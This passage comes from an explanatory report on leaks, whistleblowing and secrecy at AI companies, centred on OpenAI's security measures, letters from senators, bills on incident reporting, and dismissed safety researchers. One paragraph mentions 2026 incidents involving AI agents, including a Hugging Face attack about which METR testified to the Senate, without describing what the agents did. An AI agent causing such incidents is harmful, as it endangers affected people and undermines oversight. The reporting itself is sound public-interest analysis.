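The Astra leak is the clearest case of a disclosure leading a company to guard its secrets more aggressively. OpenAI's investigation extended to three researchers' personal phones. The company had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking. It is unclear whether checking phones has become a regular practice.

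The leak may also have affected what evaluators can see. Anthropic withheld model architectures from METR, citing a high risk of leaks. It announced this about six weeks after The Information revealed part of a competitor's architecture. But Anthropic did not mention that episode, and it had other reasons for caution, including the fear that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. METR also disclosed two security incidents on August 31. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

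Companies also restrict which staff can see a project. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, and names insiders, criminals and nation-states as threats. "Insiders" could include people who leak to newspapers, but it also covers employees who steal for a competitor or a foreign government. The conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding and the 2023 break-in at OpenAI would have given companies good reasons to restrict access even without disclosures to the press.

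Tighter access is sometimes also what the whistleblower wanted. William Saunders testified in September 2024 that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4, and the obvious remedy is to give fewer people access to the model. Dane Stuckey started as OpenAI's new chief information security officer the next month, but this is poor evidence that the testimony worked, because companies usually need more than a few weeks to hire a senior executive.

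Restricting access weakens oversight. If only ten people know about a project, fewer can notice a danger, and anyone who reports it will find it harder to stay anonymous.

### What officials asked for and what they got

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) says the letter responded to press reports, some of which came from former employees. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, a CNBC story, the senators asked how OpenAI was meeting its public commitments and how it identified cyber threats. They wanted answers by August 13.

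OpenAI replied before the deadline. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. He also promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former staff, except mutual ones, though OpenAI had announced much the same about former staff in May. The senators therefore got little that was new, but they got existing promises in writing, which made those promises easier to cite later.

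Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own letter on August 1, asking what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements so that staff could speak to federal regulators without penalty. He cited the Washington Post's report that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. His staff had already asked for OpenAI's past and current agreements, but a spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided them. Bourgeois answered that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Nine months later Grassley introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, which is still pending. His letter shows that complaints from inside OpenAI had drawn him to the subject before he wrote the bill.

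Outsiders can see little result from Saunders's Senate testimony or from the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts.

Within days of the "Right to Warn" letter, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department were about to open antitrust investigations into OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The investigations probably had nothing to do with disclosure. The letter was about safety and secrecy, while the commission's chair described her agency's work as an inquiry into investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Agencies also rarely prepare an antitrust case in a few days.

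In 2026, officials paid more attention to what AI agents had done than to what former staff had said about them. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack on September 30. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) quotes a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. The article argues against self-policing, and Koch, who wrote it with two others, founded AIWI. Altman has acknowledged delays in disclosing incidents, saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

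The dismissals of the three researchers also drew lawmakers' attention, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. No hearing or inquiry specifically about them seems to have followed by December. Congress may ask more questions next year. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to help assess the causes of AI incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and Politico reports that her version would expand incident reporting. No company has yet disclosed anything as a result of these plans, and the summer's incidents explain the plans better than any former insider's statement does.

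### Are the remaining staff afraid to speak?

Most of the evidence that OpenAI's dismissals silenced other employees comes from the dismissed researchers. In their letter, they wrote that staff could previously disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations, but that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". They blamed both the dismissals and the company's messages about them. Forlini quotes Jasmine Wang warning those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

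This is weak evidence of how many people are afraid. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, they no longer work there, and their colleagues' remarks reached the public only through them. But their explanation of the fear makes sense. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so an employee who wants to avoid the same fate can't be sure which conversations are safe, and the easiest precaution is to avoid outsiders altogether.

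OpenAI denies that it punished dissent. Its research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that they "actively encourage" internal discussion. According to Understanding AI, the company also says it is very forgiving of honest mistakes. OpenAI wants its staff to believe these statements, but the statements aren't evidence of whether they do.

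Staff had reasons to be cautious even before the dismissals. Transformer noted in 2025 that OpenAI could dismiss most of its employees at will and that they could lose large future payouts. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. The dismissals may have made an existing fear worse, but nobody has published measurements of that fear from before and after.

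The dismissals did not stop all disclosure, since people familiar with OpenAI's practices spoke to Reuters in November about weak security. Those people stayed anonymous, and some may have already left the company. Fear of official channels may lead to more leaks by pushing people to take their concerns to the press.

A good anonymous survey of staff would be better evidence than any of the evidence above. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of a company's staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its entries on the nine companies cite no such survey, and the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, four months before the dismissals.

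Companies could also publish how many reports they receive and what share are anonymous. The total is hard to interpret because it could fall if staff are afraid to report or if they have less to report. The anonymous share is more informative because employees who trust the company have less reason to hide their names. OpenAI could publish this share for the months before and after October 2026 without revealing what anyone had reported.
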